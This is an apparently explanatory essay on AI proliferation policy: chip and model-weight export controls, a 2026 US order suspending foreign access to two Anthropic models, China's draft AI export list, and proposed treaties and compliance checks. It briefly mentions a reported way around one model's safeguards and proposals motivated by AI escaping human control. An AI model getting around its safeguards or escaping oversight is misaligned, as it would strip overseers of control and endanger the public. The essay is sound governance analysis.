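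Theft is slightly better covered, because the companies that signed in Seoul promised to protect their unreleased weights. The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi might also apply if one government stole a model to help its own companies, though it never covered ordinary espionage. No text in the table limits distillation or stops a country from developing an equally dangerous model by itself.

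The American and Chinese governments would probably find it easiest to agree on keeping models from criminals and terrorists, since such people threaten both countries. Bessent announced a protocol for this purpose in May, but four months later neither government included it in its written results from Washington.

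## Can export controls on chips and models slow the spread?

Governments haven't agreed to limit the spread of models, but several restrict exports under their own laws. The United States has used export controls since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. More recently, both countries have tried to apply them to models.

### How an export control works

A government lists the goods, software and technical knowledge it wants to control, usually with measurable limits so that companies can check their own products. Anyone who wants to export a listed item must apply for a licence and state who will use the item and for what purpose. Officials may judge each application on its merits or start by presuming they will refuse it. Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. Under American rules, an engineer in California may need a licence to show controlled designs to a Chinese colleague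 in the same office, just as if she were sending them to China.

Export controls can depend on the buyer as well as the item. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for many American goods that other buyers can get without one. Listed companies can try to get around this by buying through subsidiaries. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* describes an American rule of September 2025 that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, with their stakes added together. A company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would have been covered.

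Governments also claim control over some goods made in other countries. A foreign product can need an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Another rule covers products that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so this rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* credits these rules with stopping ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments also introduced their own licensing rules in 2023.

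China has copied the practice of applying export controls to goods made abroad. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes a rule covering foreign products if Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value. A $100 million foreign machine could have needed a Chinese licence because it contained $100,000 worth of Chinese rare earths.

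Export controls work best when other supplier countries cooperate, because a customer refused in one country will try another. According to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government (August 2026), the US export agency's report on 2025 described chipmaking equipment as the main subject of the agency's coordination with allies.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and governments can watch the small number of companies that supply the advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

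A model's weights are stored as files, so they can be sent abroad over the internet without passing through customs. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive and take about four hours to download over a fast home connection.

Chip controls do lose force over time, however, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

### The American chip controls

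The first rule took effect on 7 October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) notes. Since a revision in 2023, officials have mainly measured a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. It set lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match a restricted one.

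The first version of the controls also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia got around it by slowing that connection and selling China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100. The 2023 revision closed this loophole, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400.

The US government has since changed its policy more than once. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to grant them. In January 2026 it began to consider applications for somewhat better chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided they had a TPP of no more than 21,000 and stayed within a limit on memory speed. That let Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, still exceeded the TPP limit. Fudan University describes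 a further American draft, which Bloomberg reported in March 2026. It would have made licensing depend on how much computing power a customer wanted, with the lightest treatment for orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The government withdrew the draft before publication.

Chinese developers have three main ways around the controls. One is smuggling, usually through a buyer in a third country. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so smuggling could account for a small or large part of China's supply.

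A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a foreign data centre, for instance in Malaysia. The 2022 and 2023 rules covered shipments of chips, so they didn't apply to customers who used the chips over the internet. Renting is less of a loss for the United States than smuggling, because the data centre can cut off a customer. But it has to know who the customer is, which can be hard to establish if the customer is a newly formed company.

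The third is to make chips in China. The controls on machinery matter most here, because Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines and have to use older ones. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, which suggests that Chinese factories are a long way from replacing imports.

### How much have the chip controls slowed China?

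Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate how well the controls worked. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that the controls had failed and had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He may be right about the push to develop chips, but Nvidia was losing sales because of the controls, which gave him a reason to call them a failure.

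Supporters and critics of export controls both cite DeepSeek's V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and performed about as well as the best American models of some months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Critics say V3 proves that clever engineers can do without the best hardware, but it is at least as good evidence that the earlier export rule was badly written.

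Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones, such as Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023, don't show whether export controls have slowed the spread. Without the controls, the lag might have been just as long, or Chinese developers might have caught up.

A simple calculation gives some idea of what a shortage of chips could do. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's computing power, and improvements in algorithms divide the computation needed for a given model by g every year for everybody. The follower can match today's leading model after t years, where

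g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g

| Follower's computing power | Delay if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Delay if it rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the leader's | 5 months | 8 months |
| One third | 7 months | 12 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 25 months |
| One fiftieth | 26 months | 43 months |

At the sixfold rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to having a third of the leader's computing power. If Chinese developers had only the chips China makes, about a fiftieth of the American supply, they should be more than two years behind. This comparison is rough because it sets a country's annual production against the needs of single companies. But the shortfall is so large that Chinese developers are probably making up for it in other ways, such as distillation and American chips they bought, rented or smuggled.

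The controls have probably added some months to the lag, though nobody has measured how many. They also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run once they have it, an effect that doesn't show up in comparisons of the best models. This limit matters if a government wants to run thousands of hacking agents at once, but much less for a criminal group, which can do a lot of damage with a few rented chips.

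### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration made model weights a controlled item for the first time, under entry 4E091. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Exporting them to almost any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Commerce Department argued that any export of such models, even to a customer in an allied country, raised the risk that countries like China would get them.

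The rule exempted published weights, so it would have done nothing about open-weight models. Developers could also have kept serving foreign customers through an API, because the weights would have stayed at home, and the rule would not have addressed misuse of those services. In effect, it was aimed at theft and transfer from data centres abroad.

The US export control on model weights, entry 4E091, never took effect. It was part of a rule that also limited how many chips most countries could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule. It said that the rule would burden American companies and had insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. According to Hamamoto (2026), the formal repeal and the removal of entry 4E091 came only on 19 November 2026.

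### The order of 12 June 2026

In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It restricted who could use the models, rather than the transfer of weights, which the January 2025 rule would have controlled.

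CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It had hundreds of millions of users, and an American address or bank card doesn't prove American citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed a way to check users' nationality.

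Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported much the same. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a narrow weakness justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

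Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known things they didn't tell the company. Even so, nationality was an odd criterion, because an American criminal can get around a model's safeguards just as well as a foreign one. The order would also have cut off foreign hospitals, banks and government testers that wanted to use the models for defence.

The government lifted the restriction after 18 days, but Anthropic's own limits on who can use Mythos remained. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the order a reversal of American policy. Because of this precedent, developers now have to consider that the government may suddenly cut off foreign access to a service, and foreign customers have one more reason to prefer open-weight models, which no one can switch off.

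### China's draft list

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, open and closed, since June. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models at home. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft closer to the mild end of that range. It would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

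Some entries concern dangerous capabilities directly. China would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology that helps people find software flaws. China's commerce ministry said such tools could threaten national security and humanity if "non-state actors" or other malicious groups got hold of them. Bessent described the same worry in May.

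Other entries are broader. The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026) reports that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten best models. The list also covers agents that can break a job into 20 or more steps and meet minimum rates of accuracy and success. None of these criteria measures danger, and a model's ranking is the poorest guide of the three. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting an industry's lead but not for keeping weapons from criminals.

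What the draft would require depends on how a model reaches foreign users. The table follows Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| As a light version on their own device | Not covered |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
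| By full installation on local machines abroad | Licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence for the publication |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |

A Chinese developer might wait for permission to install its model at a bank in Singapore, while a rival could publish a similar model worldwide with a licence that the ministry says it will grant almost immediately. Nanfengchuang notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. Only ERNIE 5.0 can't use the exemption for public technology, because its weights are private.

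A government whose main aim was to stop proliferation would do almost the opposite. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy. Nanfengchuang traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion before Chinese regulators blocked the deal. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also presents the list as a way to keep core technology in the country.

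Until China's final list takes effect, exporters only have to register before they send a listed technology abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro during this period, but the final list wouldn't have stopped the release either if it keeps the automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as part of the contest with Washington, which is probably the best reading for now.

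### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative that had 24 member countries by the summer, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

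The members' founding declaration of December 2025, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, already mentioned cooperating to enforce each country's own rules on sensitive technology. The new agreement adds common definitions. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and know-how whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Model weights seem to fit this definition. The signatories will also set up five working groups, including one on protecting technology.

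The United States and nine other countries have signed a declaration on AI supply chain security, but it does not yet require them to do anything specific. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, notes that the signatories have no common control list and no binding system of export restrictions. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members worried that the American proposals were too broad. Dutch participation would matter more than most because ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, is based in the Netherlands.

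A shared list could close real gaps. If Singapore and the Emirates checked the customers of their data centres as strictly as the United States wanted, smuggling and anonymous renting would become harder. But the declaration is about keeping technology from outsiders. It has no provisions for testing models or for stopping members' own companies from publishing dangerous ones.

### Delay, leverage and rivalry

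The best argument for chip controls is that they give defenders more time. The leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, so slowing these companies also delays when criminals can download a model with a given capability. Even a three-month delay for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro is worthwhile, but only if defenders use the time. The controls also do nothing about American and European developers that publish their weights.

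Controls could also give a government leverage in negotiations, such as offering access to chips in return for limits on model releases. So far the United States has mostly used this leverage for other purposes. In November 2025 it suspended for a year its rule on subsidiaries of companies on its export blacklist, and China suspended its new rare-earth rules. That trade deal included no commitments on dangerous AI capabilities. Chips could also support inspections under a future agreement.

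Export controls serve two purposes that call for different policies. Weakening a rival's army and industry means trying to keep all advanced chips from that country. Keeping hacking tools from criminals depends much more on which models companies publish in any country, including one's own. American policy has mostly followed the first aim, and the Chinese government has good reason to notice. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry was protesting against the sanctions within a week of publishing its own draft. After the San Francisco meeting, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of forming an exclusive circle.

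Xinhua reports that China will also make exports easier among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. The United States and China both offer their technology to friendly countries and withhold it from rivals, but neither has used its export controls to restrict a model out of concern that criminals might download it.

The Chinese government, unlike the American one, has authority over what a company like Moonshot publishes. A small change to the October draft would be enough to require a licence for publishing the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking ability. That requirement would do more against this kind of proliferation than tightening the chip rules again.

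## What would a new agreement contain?

If China required a licence to release dangerous models, American and French developers could still publish similar ones. An international agreement could apply the same rule to developers in all three countries. Researchers and company heads have proposed several agreements, from a ban on a single use of AI to a halt on training larger models. The broader agreements would require governments to give up much more, but wouldn't always do more to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

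### A ban on using AI for biological weapons

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that governments start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, 2026). He wanted agreements that every country could support (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also proposed that governments notify one another of AI incidents that matter for global security.

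A government would give up almost nothing by joining such a ban. The 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced these weapons, and a terrorist attack using them could hurt any of these countries. The ban wouldn't strictly need a new institution, but without one nobody would check that states obeyed it.

The convention already covers biological weapons however their makers design them, so repeating the ban for AI would change little. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, describe the request slightly differently, as an agreement on "not letting AI build biological weapons". That might oblige governments to make developers block their models from helping to build such weapons. Since users can remove safeguards from models with published weights, a government that took this duty seriously would have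 to restrict some of those models, and the agreement would no longer be narrow.

### A shared rule for releases

A shared release rule would bar developers in member countries from publishing the weights of any model above an agreed capability threshold. Developers could still sell access to such a model through an API with safeguards, but they would have to protect its weights from theft.

Several people have proposed national versions. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Belfield describes a "release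 gate", at which a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a developer may deploy a model. If the model fails, the regulator can ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. Better safeguards wouldn't help once a model's weights are published, so the regulator would often refuse to allow the release of dangerous open-weight models.

The United States, China and France would have to join, because their companies publish or could soon publish the strongest models. The national testing institutes could run the tests, though China is outside their network. Each government would restrict its own developers in return for protection from the others' releases, since a hacking model released in one country can be used to attack hospitals and banks in another.

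The agreement would need a separate security standard, because requiring developers to keep their model weights private would do little to limit their spread if poorly stored weights were stolen. Belfield cites a five-level security scale by RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping the most capable states requires level five.

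The threshold would be hard to set. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, so criminals would still have access to its hacking ability even if the agreement banned models at that level. A higher threshold would permit models more dangerous than Kimi. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only months, so a threshold that took two years to negotiate could be out of date before it took effect. The rule would be more useful for abilities that no published model has yet.

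### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its rules for frontier AI met a common minimum standard and it enforced them. The country's own regulator would oversee its companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn their secrets. The proposal borrows from the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' rules against money laundering.

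Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trade sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. A government could then stop enforcing the rules without risking its certificate only if other governments agreed to stop too.

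Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could found the organisation and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. The full report recommended that states settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit and negotiate the standards separately.

The trade ban is probably the weakest part. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Because people use AI in many ordinary jobs, a strict ban could cover most of what a country exports, while a loose one would have little effect. The proposal also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence or national security also recur in the laws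 of the places it studied. A certified country's army could therefore develop a dangerous hacking model outside the system, and thieves could steal it.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would restrict trade in just one product, the most advanced AI chips. Members would sell them in large quantities only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safeguards, which would include checks on the largest training runs and on the security of the data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits exports of nuclear material in a similar way.

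The agreement would need active help from only five suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so ordinary trade would continue. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

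Governments with strict rules at home would have another reason to join. Belfield expects them to worry about "compute havens", places whose lax rules would attract AI companies as tax havens attract money.

Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. He cited the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the existing export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. But Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so an agency without China would have no authority over the releases that matter most now. Belfield argued that his plan would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this and similar proposals also depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that aren't yet reliable enough.

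### A halt on larger models

The most drastic design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mainly fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. They say a halt would also reduce people's misuse of AI.

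One draft agreement would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some models that people can already download were trained with more compute than the proposed limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations but only about two weeks to perform 10^22. The limit on chips would therefore make it fairly hard to secretly reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations, but a small hidden cluster could still carry out runs that are supposed to be monitored.

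The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or verification harder. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build ever stronger models below the ceiling. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make the ban easier to monitor.

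The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could later join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. Members could even disrupt a project that was close to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They oppose waiting, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

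Much depends on which activities a treaty prohibits. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), also set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. But it prohibits states from allowing the deployment, transfer, possession or use of models above the ceiling, as well as their development. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so members would have had to switch off a model that the public was already using. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which is much easier to accept but leaves any dangerous ones in circulation.

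### Compute or capability?

A limit on computation has a practical advantage, because governments can estimate the size of a training run before it starts:

C = n × s × u × t

Here C is the training compute, n is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and t is the time in seconds. If a developer runs 2,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of their top speed, it uses about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can work out the most training compute it could have used in a given time.

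But the amount of computation is only an indirect sign of danger. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. A biological tool that size would fall far below the ceiling in both drafts, even if it could help design a toxin. It would also fall below the level where monitoring starts in Scher and colleagues' draft, so only Miotti's draft would regulate it. A much larger model would exceed the ceiling even if it only translated legal documents.

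Compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP must fall to 10^24 / g^t after t years to keep restricting the same capabilities.

| Years after the agreement | Ceiling needed if efficiency rises threefold a year | Ceiling needed if it rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
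| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review for this reason. At the sixfold rate, the ceiling would within three years have to drop below the point where Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. They use the threefold rate, but warn that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

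A capability threshold doesn't go out of date in this way, because it concerns what the model can do, however the developer trained it. But testers can apply it only after some training, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels that a determined developer couldn't get around. Governments may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Many would refuse to restrict skill at finding software flaws, for instance, because their own defenders need it.

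Belfield proposes that training above a set amount of computation should trigger tests, and that the results should help a regulator decide on release. This is probably the best arrangement for an agreement on proliferation, because setting the threshold too low would lead only to unnecessary tests. But his threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high for this purpose, because strong open-weight models can be trained with much less. For example, gpt-oss-120B used about a twentieth of that amount. Specialised biological tools would need a separate rule.

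### Which designs would stop a dangerous release?

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP after an agreement has taken effect. The model can take over a medium-sized company's network without an expert's help, which puts it above the agreed threshold for hacking. It gives almost no help with weapons. Its developer wants to publish the weights.

| Design | Can it publish if its country has joined? | Can it publish if its country has stayed out? |
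|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI for biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Shared release rule | No, if testers find the ability in time | Yes |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Only if the common standard allows such releases | Yes, but its country loses trade |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Yes, because the run is far below 10^26 FLOP | Yes, if it can get enough chips |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | No, because the training itself is illegal | Yes, unless export controls, sanctions or sabotage stop it first |
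| Compute cap (Miotti) | No, because both training and transfer are illegal | Yes |

If the company trained the model before the agreement took effect, the release rule and Miotti's treaty would still stop it from publishing the model. The halt would probably allow publication, because it restricts new training and preserves access to existing models.

Better algorithms would also help the company get around the ceiling. If efficiency kept rising threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^24 FLOP after about 18 months. At the sixfold rate, it could do so after about 11 months. Such a run would still need approval under the halt, but inspectors would mainly check that the developer used only permitted methods, and they wouldn't learn from this whether the model could hack.

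For this model, the release rule would achieve about as much as the halt while letting developers train what they like. The halt protects better against dangers that don't depend on publication, such as the theft of a new model or a loss of control over it. No design could stop a determined company in a country outside the agreement with a rule alone, but designs that use chips or trade at least give that country a reason to join.

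### What would other countries get in return?

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would lose little industry under a release rule. But their hospitals, universities and companies would miss out on future models that they could have downloaded for free. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest, Xinhua reports. He wants more open-source AI to reduce that asymmetry. His company depends on open models, but many governments share his concern.

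Trager and colleagues propose the most detailed package of benefits for countries without frontier AI developers. Their International AI Organization could monitor companies for governments that can't afford their own regulator. It or a separate body would share safe AI technology, and countries without frontier developers would have seats on its board. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also proposes helping countries meet international standards, since countries that regulate AI badly might be denied access to powerful AI under future rules.

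Like the nuclear agency, Belfield's agency would promote research and access as well as check safeguards. He expects critics to object that his plan, like the nuclear treaty, divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers of chips that might resent the conditions. Miotti's treaty promises only good-faith cooperation on sharing the benefits of safe AI. Many states without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have broken a similar promise on disarmament, so they may want a firmer commitment.

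Access to trade and chips is also a weak reward, since most of these countries already have it and would be joining to avoid losing it. A better offer would replace what the release rule takes away, for example through guaranteed access to closed models at a fair price and early warning of software flaws those models find. The guarantee would have to bind the supplier's government as well as the company. Otherwise, an order like the American one of June 2026 could leave a health ministry that had given up open-weight models with no model of its own to fall back on.

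### When would the limits end?

A government is more likely to accept limits on a valuable technology if it knows how they could end. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how one country can leave.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed halt once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation exist. They think this could take decades. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ceiling when it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Both tests rely heavily on judgement, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would press for the limits to be lifted.

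Finke compares possible conditions for ending the agreement by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can check them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is familiar and easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the wait preparing to race as soon as the agreement expired. Progress in safety research and in society's defences tracks the danger best, but governments would argue about how much is enough.

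A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to confirm. But it would show only that the permitted models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. Scher and colleagues also suggest the creation of a single global AI project as a condition, but this might never happen. If the project needed a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

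Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the five years would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, so members would have to lower the ceiling on computation or restrict research in the meantime.

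A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume training before the outsider was ready. But such a clause can end an agreement that is working. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had made with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

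Finke thinks a capability threshold that measured the danger accurately wouldn't need a separate condition for relaxing it. For example, if a rule restricted the release of models that can break into a typical company's network, testers could update the simulated network as real defences improved. A model that was too dangerous to publish in 2026 might then pass in 2029. A limit on help with biological weapons would probably have to last longer, because defences against new diseases improve much more slowly.

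## How could countries check that others comply?

A company can't publish a model's weights in secret, so other governments would soon notice if it broke a rule on releases. They could download the model and test it themselves. Most other limits in the proposed agreements concern what happens inside data centres and laboratories, where a government could try to hide violations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from declarations. Each country lists its large groups of AI chips and their uses, and the others check that the list is true and complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how some American nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia worked the same way. Each side reported its weapons, and the other checked the report with satellites and inspections. A country that wants to cheat has to get past only one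 check and will choose the weakest, so strict checks on training records achieve little if nobody looks for hidden data centres.

### Who has the chips?

An inventory of advanced chips could begin at the factories, because few companies make them. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number and buyer, and later owners would report every sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips.

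Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check 150 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 16, they must check about 17,000 to have the same chance.

Inspectors already know how to do this kind of sampling. Accounting for the millions of chips sold before any inventory existed would be harder, since owners would have to register them afterwards and some were smuggled. Governments can look for undeclared sites by checking for unexplained electricity use, heat on infrared satellite images, and purchases of specialised equipment. The nuclear agency's inspectors also visit plants during construction to look for hidden rooms, and they could do the same at data centres.

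Satellites can miss a data centre that is underground, underwater or split among many small sites. But the people who help hide it could reveal it. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience building data centres underwater, so a government that wanted one would have to trust those companies' staff to keep it secret.

Countries would reveal relatively little by sharing an inventory of their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and the location of a data centre is less sensitive.

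### What are the chips doing?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours, chip type, user and model for every computing job. Auditors would compare the total chip-hours logged with what the company's chips could have supplied. The aim is to let a company prove that it has cut the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable, in the paper's example from 66% to 20%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such records of computing use, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

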